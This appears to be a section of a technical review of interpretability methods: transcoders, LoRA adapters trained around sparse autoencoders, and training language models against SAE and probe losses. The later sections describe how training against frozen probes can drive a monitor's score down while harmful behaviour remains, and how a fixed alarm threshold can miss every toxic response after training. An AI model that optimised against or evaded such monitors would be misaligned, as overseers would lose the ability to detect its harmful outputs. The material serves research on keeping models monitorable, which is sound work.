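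Comparing Jacobians gives evidence about whether a transcoder matches the MLP's mechanism as well as its output. Many transcoder latents nearly copy single neurons, reading from and writing to almost the same directions. Two thirds of the way through the network, these copies account for more than half of all latent activity in most of the transcoders tested. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian has a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the MLP's. The neuron copies alone reach the same figure, while the remaining latents together reach only about 0.05. In late layers, pruned neurons without any correction match or exceed the full transcoder on this measure. Some agreement is expected because the neurons are part of the original computation, which is also a good reason to use them.

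Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders from different seeds. With 32,000 latents per transcoder, about 9,800 recurred in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron copies. With one million latents, only 22,000 recurred, and 10,500 of those were neuron copies. Many of the extra latents in a very large transcoder are therefore unstable, although about half of the stable ones are not copies of any single neuron.

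Transcoders did better at finding specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that detect particular two-word phrases, which might be useful when studying early layers. The chosen transcoder latent activated most strongly on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. The researchers are unsure whether the original model truly represents these phrases as separate features. Their Jacobian test can't settle this because it measures only the effects of small changes around a given input, not those of larger interventions. A network whose neurons have known meanings would allow a stricter test of what a transcoder recovers.

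## Fine-tuning a language model around a fixed autoencoder

Training an SAE on a network's outputs leaves the network unchanged. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) instead freezes a trained SAE and fine-tunes the language model around it, to reduce the damage that inserting the SAE does. The paper cites an experiment in which inserting a TopK SAE into GPT-4 raised its loss to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Because fine-tuning changes the model, whether its outputs and internals still match the original's becomes a practical question.

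### Low-rank adaptation and the procedure

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a common way to fine-tune a large model cheaply. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it. If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the layer computes

$$\hat{h}(\mathbf{x}) = W_0\mathbf{x} + AB\mathbf{x},$$

where $A$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns and $B$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. $B$ compresses the input to $r$ numbers, and $A$ spreads those over the outputs. A square matrix as wide as Gemma-2-2B's activations has 5.3 million entries, while $A$ and $B$ with a rank of 64 have about 295,000 between them. Such a pair is called an adapter.

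A low rank limits the number of directions in which the correction can act, but not the correction's size. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) gives the more general formula, which multiplies $AB$ by a constant that scales the correction up or down.

The procedure of Chen and colleagues has four steps.

1. Take a trained SAE and freeze it.
2. Insert it after the chosen layer, so that the later layers receive its reconstruction in place of the activation.
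3. Freeze the model's weights and add adapters to the attention and MLP sublayers.
4. Run text through the original model without the SAE and through the adapted model with it, and train the adapters to bring the two sets of predictions together.

The training loss is $\mathrm{KL}(\hat{\mathbf{y}}, \mathbf{y})$, the same KL divergence used for end-to-end SAEs, except that $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ comes from the adapted model. The loss has no term for intermediate activations.

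The type of SAE determines which layers can have adapters. A JumpReLU SAE has no fixed number of active latents, so adapters placed before it could change the activations until more latents crossed their thresholds. The reconstruction would then improve only because the SAE had become less sparse. For JumpReLU SAEs, Chen and colleagues therefore adapted only the layers after the SAE. A TopK SAE always keeps the same number of latents, so they adapted every layer.

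### How much of the gap closed, and at what cost

The largest set of experiments used Gemma Scope, a published collection of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. Chen and colleagues trained the adapters on 15 million tokens and varied the number of active latents, dictionary size, layer, adapter rank and model size, up to 27 billion parameters. The adapters closed 30 to 55% of the loss gap, leaving a gap of 0.01 to 0.17 nats. The improvement was largest for SAEs with few active latents or small dictionaries and for larger models, possibly because those gaps were initially wider. Higher ranks reliably gave a lower loss, and the adapters were still improving when training stopped.

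Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of measurements for one SAE in this collection, lists a loss of 2.94 nats for the model alone and 3.05 with the SAE. Closing 30 to 55% of that gap would leave 0.05 to 0.08 nats. Equivalently, the SAE lowers the typical probability given to the correct token from 5.3% to 4.7%, and the adapters would raise it to about 5%.

To compare training times, Chen and colleagues trained their own SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with 64 active latents, and adapted the models around saved checkpoints. On Gemma, the adapted model reached a loss of 2.60 after 12 hours, including the SAE's own training, compared with 59 hours for an ordinary TopK SAE and 37 for one trained end to end. The claim that the method is up to 20 times faster comes from a loss of 2.57, which the adapted model also reached at 12 hours and the end-to-end SAE reached at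 243. On Llama, the advantage shrank from about 10 times at a loss of 2.73 to about 2 times at 2.70, and the end-to-end SAE eventually reached 2.67, which the adapted model never did.

These ratios depend on how well the end-to-end SAEs were trained. Chen and colleagues did not tune the learning rate, and they stopped after more than a week, unsure whether training had converged. They also used the version trained on outputs alone, without the added loss on later activations. They could not compare against a short fine-tune at the end of ordinary SAE training, an alternative that needs less compute, because Karvonen had not yet proposed it.

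The paper also estimates that adapting a model is ten million times faster than training it from scratch together with the SAE. This is based on comparing adaptation, which used 15 million tokens and 3% of the parameters, with Gemma's original training on 6 trillion tokens. It is a rough estimate of the work saved, because nobody had trained a model of Gemma's size jointly with an SAE.

### Several autoencoders at once

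Chen and colleagues also inserted several existing SAEs, each with 50 active latents, into Llama-3.1-8B at once. Five SAEs raised the loss to almost 10 nats, which is higher than the loss of a model that ignores context and predicts each token from its overall frequency. The researchers then trained adapters on every layer with all the SAEs in place. With seven SAEs, at every fourth layer from 4 to 28, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78 nats. With three SAEs, it fell from 3.55 to 2.45 nats, which is lower than the loss with a single SAE and no adapters.

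A loss of 7.83 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 0.04% for the correct token, and a loss of 2.78 nats to about 6%. The adapters therefore turned a useless model into a working one. They also had much more damage to repair than in the experiments with one SAE, so the adapted layers could depart further from the original computation.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) offers one way to look for such a departure. It studies replacements for all of a model's MLPs under three conditions: each replacement receives the original model's activations, receives activations that already contain the errors of earlier replacements, or is the only replacement in the model. A replacement that exactly copied its layer's computation would perform about equally well in all three. The equivalent test for adapted models would be to insert only some of the SAEs. If each adapter only corrected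 the error of a nearby SAE, removing that SAE should do little harm. If the adapters depended on the whole set of SAEs, the model might do badly with any other combination. Chen and colleagues report the loss only with the full set inserted.

### Concept separation, interpretability and steering

Chen and colleagues also ran tests from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of eight tests. Three of the eight are the insertion test, automated interpretability and probing, which *SAEBench* does with one or more latents.

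Spurious correlation removal (SCR) begins with a deliberately misleading dataset. Suppose all the professors in it are men and all the nurses are women. A classifier trained to tell the professions apart can succeed by detecting gender. The researchers set the latents most associated with gender to zero and measure the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. The score is

$$\frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{before}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{before}}},$$

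where the oracle is a classifier trained on data without the misleading correlation. If removing the latents raises accuracy from 60 to 75% and the oracle reaches 90%, the score is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses a separate classifier for each of several classes. The researchers remove the latents most relevant to one class and measure how much accuracy each classifier loses. The score is the loss for that class's classifier minus the average loss for the others. If the nurse classifier loses 20 percentage points and the others lose 5 on average, the score is 0.15. An SAE scores higher on both SCR and TPP when it keeps concepts in separate groups of latents.

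Absorption is a fault caused by the pressure for sparsity. A latent for words starting with "S" might be active on 95% of them but not on the rest, because more specific latents already cover those. A lower absorption score is better. Chen and colleagues did not run the two remaining tests. RAVEL, the causal editing test with Tokyo and Paris, was not yet available in the benchmark, and the unlearning test, which suppresses knowledge of biology, is meant for models trained to follow instructions.

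Adding rank-64 adapters to all layers of Gemma-2-2B raised one TopK SAE's best SCR score from 0.448 to 0.526 and its average SCR score from 0.289 to 0.314. The average TPP score rose from 0.111 to 0.145, while the automated interpretability score barely changed, going from 0.832 to 0.830.

The rises are informative only if they are larger than the noise in the tests. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran each test five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed, and derived how large a difference between two single runs must be to be reliable. The last column below applies his formula to his results for a Gemma-2-2B SAE with 16,384 latents, close to the 18,432 in Chen and colleagues' SAE.

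| Test | Original model | Adapted model | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, 20 latents removed | 0.327 | 0.336 | about 0.04 |
| SCR, 100 latents removed | 0.400 | 0.526 | about 0.08 |
| TPP, 20 latents removed | 0.039 | 0.085 | about 0.08 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.372 | 0.412 | about 0.02 |
| Probing, 1 latent | 0.732 | 0.760 | about 0.02 |
| Probing, 5 latents | 0.875 | 0.875 | about 0.02 |
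| Automated interpretability | 0.832 | 0.830 | about 0.01 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 | not audited |

Chen and colleagues tested SCR at seven settings, and nearly three quarters of the rise in the average comes from one of them, the removal of 100 latents. The rise at that setting is well above the noise, but Chanin found that SCR is a poor measure there. On artificial data with known features, SAEs that recovered the true features better tended to score slightly lower when 100 latents were removed. Even with 10 removed, a perfect SAE scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. TPP rose at all seven settings, but most of the rises are within the noise, and the score for 500 latents falls as an SAE trains. Chanin advises against using either test.

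The probing result is more credible because probing scores tracked the recovery of true features fairly well in Chanin's audit. But the gain disappears when the classifier can use two latents (0.832 against 0.833), and the gain would also fall below the threshold of about 0.035 calculated from a larger SAE.

SCR, TPP and probing need only the SAE and stored activations from its layer. Adapters placed after the SAE therefore cannot affect these scores, and any real change must come from the adapters before it. If the latents do separate concepts better, it is because the adapted model produces different activations at that layer. The scores do not measure the repaired later layers or the original model. RAVEL would have tested those later layers, because it feeds edited latents back into the model and reads its answers.

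Because of this limitation, Chen and colleagues devised a steering test. Steering strengthens a feature during a run to change what the model writes. They replaced the activation $\mathbf{x}$ with

$$\mathbf{x} + \alpha(\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{v})\mathbf{v},$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ is the latent's direction, scaled to length 1. This multiplies the activation's component along $\mathbf{v}$ by $1+\alpha$, so with $\alpha = 2$ a component of 3 becomes 9. Successful steering should make texts about the feature more likely without doing the same for unrelated texts. The researchers chose latents for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19, and tuned $\alpha$ separately for the original and adapted models. The unrelated texts included recipes, legal writing and Arabic tweets.

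On a scale where the likelihoods before steering run from 0 to 100, the adapted model's advantage on relevant texts was 2.50 points for the Trump latent and between 0.44 and 0.97 for the other three. The 90% intervals all exclude zero, though barely for machine learning (0.86 ± 0.82). Effects on unrelated texts hardly changed, except for a small improvement with the machine learning latent. Four latents are a small sample, but an advantage for the adapted model makes sense, because its later layers were trained on activations built entirely from the SAE's directions and may have become more responsive to them. That helps with steering the adapted model, but it also means that steering it may exaggerate how much a direction matters in the original.

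### Capability with and without the autoencoder

Chen and colleagues conclude that adapting the model does not harm its general capabilities. They tested three sizes of Gemma 2 on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many subjects, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.5.

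| Model and test | Original with SAE | Adapted with SAE | Original without SAE | Adapted without SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, MMLU | 44.2 | 45.8 | 49.3 | 50.0 |
| 2B, HellaSwag | 50.9 | 52.1 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| 9B, MMLU | 64.2 | 65.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| 9B, HellaSwag | 58.3 | 59.6 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| 27B, MMLU | 70.9 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| 27B, HellaSwag | 61.0 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 65.5 |

With the SAE inserted, the adapters helped in all six comparisons. Without it, they raised five scores slightly and lowered one, MMLU on the 9B model, from 70.0 to 68.8. That drop is the largest change in MMLU without the SAE. It is about twice its standard error if the two results are treated as independent, while the rises for the 2B and 27B models are only a little above one standard error. The table therefore supports a weaker claim, that any harm is small. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models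 repeat common falsehoods, also rose in some cases and fell in others, but their standard errors of about 1.6 points are too large to show whether the adapters helped or hurt.

The adapted model with its SAE also remains worse than the original without one. On MMLU, the adapters recovered about 30% of the points the 2B model lost when the SAE was inserted, bringing it to 45.8, compared with 49.3 for the original. Someone who needs to run the SAE all the time, for example to monitor the model, would still lose 3.5 points.

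Benchmarks are also a coarse test of whether the adapted model has changed. Its loss or its KL divergence from the original, measured with the SAE removed, would be more sensitive, but the paper reports only benchmark scores for that condition. Sensitivity matters here because adapters trained around an SAE can still affect the model after the SAE is removed. *Resa* (2025) relies on this to transfer reasoning skills. It inserts a frozen SAE into a model, trains low-rank adapters around it, and then removes the SAE before the model is used.

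The capability benchmark results are for Gemma, while the experiments that adapted several SAEs at once used Llama. The benchmarks therefore don't directly support the claim in the paper's summary that doing so leaves general capabilities unharmed.

The improvement is uneven across tokens. In a sample of 15 million tokens, adaptation increased the loss with the SAE inserted on 37%. Most changes in either direction were between 0.01 and 1 nat, so the average gain comes from many small decreases in loss, partly offset by many small increases. Some of these increases are harmless. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 20%, inserting the SAE raises it to 30%, and the adapters bring it back to 22%. The loss on that token rises from 1.20 to 1.51 nats even though the prediction is closer to the original model's. Breaking down the KL divergence by token would separate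 such cases from real departures from the original model's predictions.

### Which network the latents describe

If the adapters are only in layers after the SAE, the SAE receives exactly the same activations as in the original model. Each latent is active on the same tokens and with the same strength, so a label for what activates it remains as accurate as before. But the later layers have changed, so the latent may affect the predictions differently. With adapters on all layers, both what activates a latent and how it affects the predictions can change. The automated interpretability score doesn't rule this out, because it is based on new descriptions written for the adapted model, not the original ones.

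An invented example shows how an adapter could mislead. Suppose the next layer reads two entries of the activation with weights (0, 1), so its output equals the second entry. In ordinary text the two entries are almost always equal, but the SAE loses the second, so (3, 3) becomes (3, 0) and the output falls from 3 to 0. A rank-1 adapter that adds (1, −1) to the weights repairs this by changing them to (1, 0), which gives an output of 3 with or without the SAE. The model passes the insertion test and keeps its capabilities, but its output now depends on the first entry. Removing the latent for that entry would change the adapted model's output but not the original's.

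Training on KL divergence might lead a model to make the same predictions through different internal computations. To check for this, Chen and colleagues measured the distance and cosine similarity between the activations after the SAE and those of the original model, over 500,000 tokens. The adapters slightly reduced the distance and slightly raised the similarity. Chen and colleagues conclude that the adapters bring the computation of the model with the SAE closer to that of the original model.

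Braun and colleagues found that SAEs trained on outputs alone left later activations much further from the originals. This result is evidence against that failure here, although Chen's training loss did not target those activations either. But the test cannot show that the adapted model follows the same path as the original. In the example, suppose the layer writes its output into a third entry. The activations are then (3, 3, 3) in the original model, (3, 0, 0) in the unadapted model with the SAE, and (3, 0, 3) in the adapted one. The adapter reduces the distance to the original from 4.2 to 3 and raises the cosine similarity from 0.58 to 0.82, even though it made the output depend on a different entry. Any adapter that restores a correct output will tend to improve both measures, whichever inputs it uses.

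When Chen and colleagues adapted only the first layer after the SAE, they got 88% of the loss reduction that came from adapting all the later layers. Adapting a single layer further away helped less. The researchers suggest that the mechanism may be fairly simple. Someone could also adapt just one layer and leave every other weight unchanged, which would confine the uncertainty to that layer. A simple adapter isn't necessarily faithful, though, since the misleading adapter in the example also affects one layer and has a rank of only 1.

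A stronger training objective would also constrain the intermediate steps. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains sparse adapters, added to a base model's MLPs, to reproduce a second model trained for reasoning. Its loss covers the predictions and the activations at every layer, and includes "bridging" terms that pass one model's activations through the remaining layers of the other and penalise any difference in the predictions. These terms test whether the two models can use each other's intermediate results, which a small distance between activations does not ensure. The misleading adapter could still satisfy them if later layers read only the third entry, so interventions on individual latents would also be needed, such as removing the same latent in the original and adapted models and comparing the effects.

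### Circuits in adapted and unadapted models

Chen and colleagues consider the method most promising for circuit analysis, but they acknowledge that they have not shown that it finds more faithful circuits. Researchers usually find circuits of SAE latents by leaving the model unchanged and adding the SAE's reconstruction error back as a fixed term. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which tests how consistent circuits are, takes this approach.

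The drawback is that part of the computation runs through the error term, which has no interpretable parts. Karvonen notes that this term is often among the most important contributors to the behaviour under study. Adapting the model to work on the reconstructions alone removes the need for it. A circuit found this way can account for everything that passes through the SAEs, but it is a circuit of the adapted model. To explain the original model, a researcher would still have to check the circuit in that model, with the error terms restored.

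A different approach is to interpret the adapters themselves. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) fine-tunes models on a new task using adapters with sparse latents, which implement the new behaviour directly. This removes one source of mismatch, because nobody has to fit an SAE to the adapters afterwards. The circuits describe what fine-tuning added, but most of the computation in the frozen base model remains unexplained. Sparse adapters might make it easier to see what the repair consists of in an adapted model like that of Chen and colleagues.

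### Fine-tuning the autoencoder instead

Karvonen's results are the main reason to doubt that the model needs to be changed at all. On Gemma-2-2B, he compared adapting the model with briefly fine-tuning the SAE, using a TopK SAE with 65,000 latents, 80 of them active, and 25 million tokens of training for each method. Fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting all the model's layers and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE. It also took slightly less time. Combining the methods added little because their gains largely overlapped.

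The difference from using adapters on all layers is small enough that a higher adapter rank could reverse it. Karvonen used rank 16, while Chen and colleagues often used 64 and found that higher ranks reliably lowered the loss. Even then, most of the improvement would be available without altering the model, which is the more important result.

The source of the errors that both methods correct is uncertain. One possible source is the component of a model's activations along the direction in which they vary most, which can be so large that an SAE reconstructs it poorly. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a bypass that restores this component after the SAE. The bypass removed 43.8% of the loss gap in Qwen-2.5-7B, comparable to what adapters achieve. It removed only 4.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 2.8% in Gemma-2-9B, so this error can't account for most of the gains that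 Chen and colleagues found on the Gemma models.

On SAEBench, fine-tuned TopK SAEs improved on SCR and TPP but did worse on RAVEL and unlearning, with small and inconsistent changes overall. Karvonen thus obtained gains on SCR and TPP like those Chen and colleagues had reported, but without changing the model. Given Chanin's criticism of those two tests, neither set of gains is strong evidence of better features. The fall on RAVEL is more worrying, since it is one of the tests never run on the adapted models. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) finds that the short fine-tune can also improve transcoders inserted into a model.

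Fine-tuning the SAE is the better choice for explaining an existing model with a single SAE. It reduces loss by about as much as adapting the model does, and it leaves the model unchanged, although it changes the latents. In three of the four SAEs that Karvonen examined, the directions that latents write shifted more than the patterns that activate them, so existing labels and steering results might no longer hold exactly. Adapting only the model's later layers avoids this problem. That could justify it for a published SAE whose latents researchers have already labelled and plan to keep using, provided they accept that they are describing the adapted model.

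The case for changing the model is stronger when several SAEs are used together. Karvonen did not test that setting, and his results don't show that fine-tuning the SAEs could reduce the loss with seven of them from 7.83 nats to close to 2.78.

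## Putting the tool's score into the training loss

Chen and colleagues adapted a finished model to existing SAEs. Researchers can also intervene earlier by adding an interpretability tool's score to the network's training loss. Lai and Heimersheim did this with SAEs in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models* (2024). Wehner and Fritz used probes, simpler tools that each detect one chosen property, in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025). The Goodhart objection to SAEs trained on a network's outputs applies more strongly here, because the network itself can change to improve the score. Both pairs of researchers tested their trained networks with newly fitted tools.

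### Training a model and its autoencoders together

Lai and Heimersheim trained a small language model and a set of SAEs at the same time, on the combined loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\lambda_i\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rec}}_i}{\|X_i\|} + \mathcal{L}^{\text{sparse}}_i\right).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss. For the SAE at layer $i$, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{rec}}_i$ is the reconstruction error, $\mathcal{L}^{\text{sparse}}_i$ is the sparsity penalty, and $\lambda_i$ sets how strongly these two terms affect training. Ordinary SAE training adjusts only the SAE to reduce these terms. With this loss, the model can also reduce them by producing activations that are easier to write as a sum of a few directions. A term added to steer training towards a certain kind of solution is called a regulariser.

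The loss divides the reconstruction error by $\|X_i\|$, the length of the activations, because the model could otherwise lower the error by shrinking them. If every activation became ten times smaller, the SAE's errors would shrink in proportion, so the squared error would fall by a factor of 100 even though the reconstruction was no better. This would do the model little harm, because GPT-2-type models rescale their activations anyway. Dividing by $\|X_i\|$ weakens the incentive to shrink activations but doesn't remove it. With the usual squared error, the ratio would still fall by a factor of ten, and so would the sparsity penalty. Shrinkage is unlikely to explain the results, though, because they come from new SAEs judged on L0 and the loss gap, and shrinking all the activations would improve neither.

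The model had four layers and 64-dimensional activations, and was trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Lai and Heimersheim placed SAEs before and after every layer and aimed for about 10 active latents in each. After training, they fitted new SAEs to this regularised model and to one trained without the extra terms, using a range of sparsity levels, and averaged the results over ten independently trained pairs of models.

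At about 50 active latents, the regularised model had a smaller loss gap at every layer. Across the range of settings, the advantage was reliable at most layers, but at layer 3 the new SAEs were usually better and occasionally worse than those for the ordinary model. The regularised model also had a smaller joint gap, measured with all the SAEs inserted at once. The result at 50 latents is less impressive than it sounds, because describing 64 numbers with 50 latents barely simplifies them.

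The regularised model also predicted slightly better than the ordinary one after the same number of training steps. Lai and Heimersheim suggest that the extra terms reduced overfitting, since the corpus is so small that the model trains on it several times and can start to memorise it. If so, the benefit might disappear in a large language model trained on far more text, while any drawback of the extra terms would remain. They don't know whether larger models would show the same result, and they warn that setting the coefficients too high harms performance. They chose coefficients that made the effect easy to see and did not study smaller ones.

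### Why the original autoencoders were discarded

A reader asked why the researchers had not evaluated the SAEs trained alongside the model. Lai replied that those SAEs were quite good and that he was using them in other experiments. But to present the method as regularisation, he had to show that the model's own weights had changed. A good score from a co-trained SAE could just mean that the SAE had trained well. A new SAE is trained from scratch, so if it scores better on the regularised model, the difference must come from that model's activations. The reader had suggested another reason, that an SAE trained alongside the model might seem more interpretable than it is, and new SAEs help with that problem too.

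A better SAE score still doesn't guarantee better features. Lai and Heimersheim point out that the model could merge several features into one latent, which would improve L0 and the loss gap but make the model harder to interpret. In a play script, for example, capital letters and speakers' names often occur together. If the model stored both properties along one direction, an SAE fitted to it could use one latent with two meanings instead of two separate latents, and its score could improve. A regularised network can merge features in its own activations, whereas an ordinary SAE can merge them only in its description of the network. An SAE fitted to the regularised network would therefore be describing it correctly when it showed the features as merged. Lai and Heimersheim saw no evidence of merging in the features they worked with, but they did not report measuring it.

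The model trained with the extra loss terms has a similar average loss to the ordinary model, but nobody compared their predictions on individual characters, and the extra terms were meant to change the internal activations. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the two models match, either in their outputs or internally.

Nobody seems to have published a replication on a larger model by October 2026. Lai and Heimersheim mentioned GPT-2 small as a possible next step, perhaps by fine-tuning it instead of training it from scratch. Training time is one obstacle, since Chen and colleagues judged this joint training far slower than their adapters. Lai called the adapter method more practical but still saw a need for methods that let the features and the weights shape each other without freezing either.

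### Probes as training signals

An SAE looks for features that nobody has named in advance. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect one chosen property from a network's activations. The simplest kind computes

$$p(\mathbf{x}) = s(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b), \qquad s(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}},$$

where $\mathbf{w}$ is a direction learned from labelled examples, $b$ is an offset, and $s$ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1.

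Wehner and Fritz used probes to make Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, less toxic. They asked it to respond to toxic comments from online discussions, averaged its activations at layer 20 over each response, and trained each probe on 500 responses that a separate text classifier had labelled. They chose toxicity as a test case for properties such as deception, which are harder to recognise from outputs. Probes would be more useful for those properties, since toxicity is easy to detect in the text itself.

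Their first method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses. For each of 10,000 prompts, the original model wrote five responses. The one with the lowest probe score became the preferred response $y^+$, and the one with the highest became the rejected response $y^-$. Training then minimised

$$-\log s\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_0(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_0(y^-|x)}\right),$$

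where $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the trained and original models give to a response to prompt $x$, and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the trained model favours the preferred response more strongly than the original did. The probe only chooses the pairs, so training never calculates how a change in the activations would alter its score.

The other method put the probe directly into the loss. The model learned to imitate toxic comments, as it might when training on unfiltered social media, with the loss

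$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \mu\, p(\mathbf{x}).$$

The probe stayed frozen and the weight $\mu$ was 1, so training could adjust the model in whichever direction most reduced the probe's score. The aim was for the model to learn from the text without becoming as toxic as the people who wrote it.

Wehner and Fritz measured each probe's accuracy by its AUC, the probability that it scores a random toxic response higher than a random non-toxic one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They fitted held-out probes before training but did not use them in training, and they fitted new probes afterwards. Before training, 22 to 23% of the model's responses were toxic.

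| Training | Toxic responses | AUC, probe used in training | AUC, held-out probe | AUC, new probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier | 11% | none | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no probe penalty | 38% | 0.974 (not used) | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
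| Imitation, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

After training with one probe's score in the imitation loss, that probe's AUC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 after ordinary imitation. A new probe reached 0.973, so the model still contained the information. With DPO, the probes used in training stayed accurate, leaving little for new probes to recover. The largest decline in AUC followed DPO with pairs chosen by the text classifier, which involved no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing pairs by probe encourages the model to keep the relevant features. That explanation is uncertain because the model is trained only on pairs of texts in either case.

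The probes did not noticeably reduce performance. Within each method, adding probes to training changed the loss on Wikipedia text by less than 0.01 nats. But the results come from a single random seed, and the toxicity rates from 100 prompts. Each rate has a standard error of three to five percentage points, so the difference between 38 and 35% could easily be chance. In a separate comparison, Wehner and Fritz raised $\mu$ from 1 to 1,000, and toxicity stayed between 32 and 42% with no consistent trend. The imitation experiment therefore shows that probes can survive a penalty that had little clear effect on behaviour, but not that they can survive an effective one.

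A monitor can also fail despite a high AUC, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm at 0.5. Training lowers the scores of toxic responses from 0.9 to 0.4 and those of harmless ones from 0.2 to 0.1. The AUC is perfect both times, but after training the monitor misses every toxic response. Wehner and Fritz believe that something like this happened in their models and that a lower threshold would restore much of the accuracy.

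### Fitting a fresh tool after training

Fitting a new tool can show whether the original tool and the network have merely adapted to each other. If the co-trained SAEs had been the only ones to perform well on the Shakespeare model, the gain would have been specific to those pairs of SAE and model. If an old probe fails on a fine-tuned model and a new one succeeds, the model still represents the property and the old probe is out of date. This can easily happen, because many directions can detect the same property. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten toxicity probes to different samples, and the probes had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25.

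A probe can lose accuracy during training even when the network isn't trained against it. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for its code during training, without using any probe in the reward. The accuracy of a probe frozen at the start still fell from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each stage fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered only part of the loss. An experiment that trains against a probe therefore needs a comparison model that received similar training without it.

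A good result from a newly fitted SAE is the improvement the researchers wanted, but a good result from a newly fitted probe means only that people can still monitor the property, not that the model's behaviour has improved. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) used probes for harmful content as the training signal for models that answer harmful requests. When the probes stayed frozen, the probe loss fell to zero, but harmfulness remained above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. Newly fitted probes could still detect harmful content in these models.

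When the researchers instead updated the probes after every training step, harmfulness fell substantially. The same approach raised another model's honesty score from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe, and to 0.75 with a set of them. The models kept at least 95% of their original performance on general benchmarks, although the researchers selected them partly for that. After training, new linear probes detected harmfulness with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 in the original models, and dishonesty with an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. The benchmarks did not capture all the damage. A probe's score can penalise a bad response but does not specify a good one, and many of the less harmful responses were garbled or changed the subject. At most 1% were explicit refusals.

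The fresh-probe check also has limits. The main AUC figures in this study come from a fixed set of labelled texts, so they show that the model still distinguishes harmful from harmless text when reading, but they don't directly show that a probe would catch the model's own next harmful response. Some of the signal may also come from the words in the texts, as it did in Heap and colleagues' random networks. If a fresh probe fails, the network may have lost the property or may represent it in a way this type of probe can't read, and only a different tool or a test of behaviour could tell which.

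For SAEs, the check misses features that the network itself has merged, because every new SAE will also recover them merged. The check also cannot show that the regularised network works like an ordinary one.

### The case for guiding training by interpretability

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, argues in *Intentionally designing the future of AI* for using them throughout training. The essay describes current practice as guesswork, in which developers choose data, train a model, test it, and try again. Under what it calls "intentional design," developers would see what a model is about to learn from each example and choose which parts to keep.

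One of its illustrations is a text that solves simple mathematics problems in the voice of a pirate. A model trained on many such texts improves at mathematics but also starts talking like a pirate. To separate these effects, the essay calculates a score for each SAE latent,

$$a_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} z_{j,t}\,(\mathbf{d}_j\cdot\mathbf{g}_t),$$

where $z_{j,t}$ is the latent's strength at token $t$, $\mathbf{d}_j$ is its direction, and $\mathbf{g}_t$ is the gradient, the direction in which a change to the activation would raise the loss fastest. A large score, positive or negative, means that training on this text would push strongly on that latent. Its label then suggests what the model would learn. In the example, the affected latents include mathematics and pirate speech, but also encouraging language and phrases that begin with "So".

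According to Goodfire, deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because training on the data still favours pirate speech, so the model learns another way to express it. The company therefore aims to avoid "fighting backprop". Backprop, short for backpropagation, is the process that calculates how each weight should change. An intervention is more likely to work if it leaves the model an easy way to learn the desired behaviour.

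*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to false claims made by the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. Goodfire, in its announcement of the same name, calls the work the first concrete demonstration of intentional design. Probes flag claims that are likely to be false, and the model then keeps, retracts or corrects each one. Other probes score the result, and that score becomes part of the reward. These reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model can affect its score only through the text it writes, not directly through its own activations.

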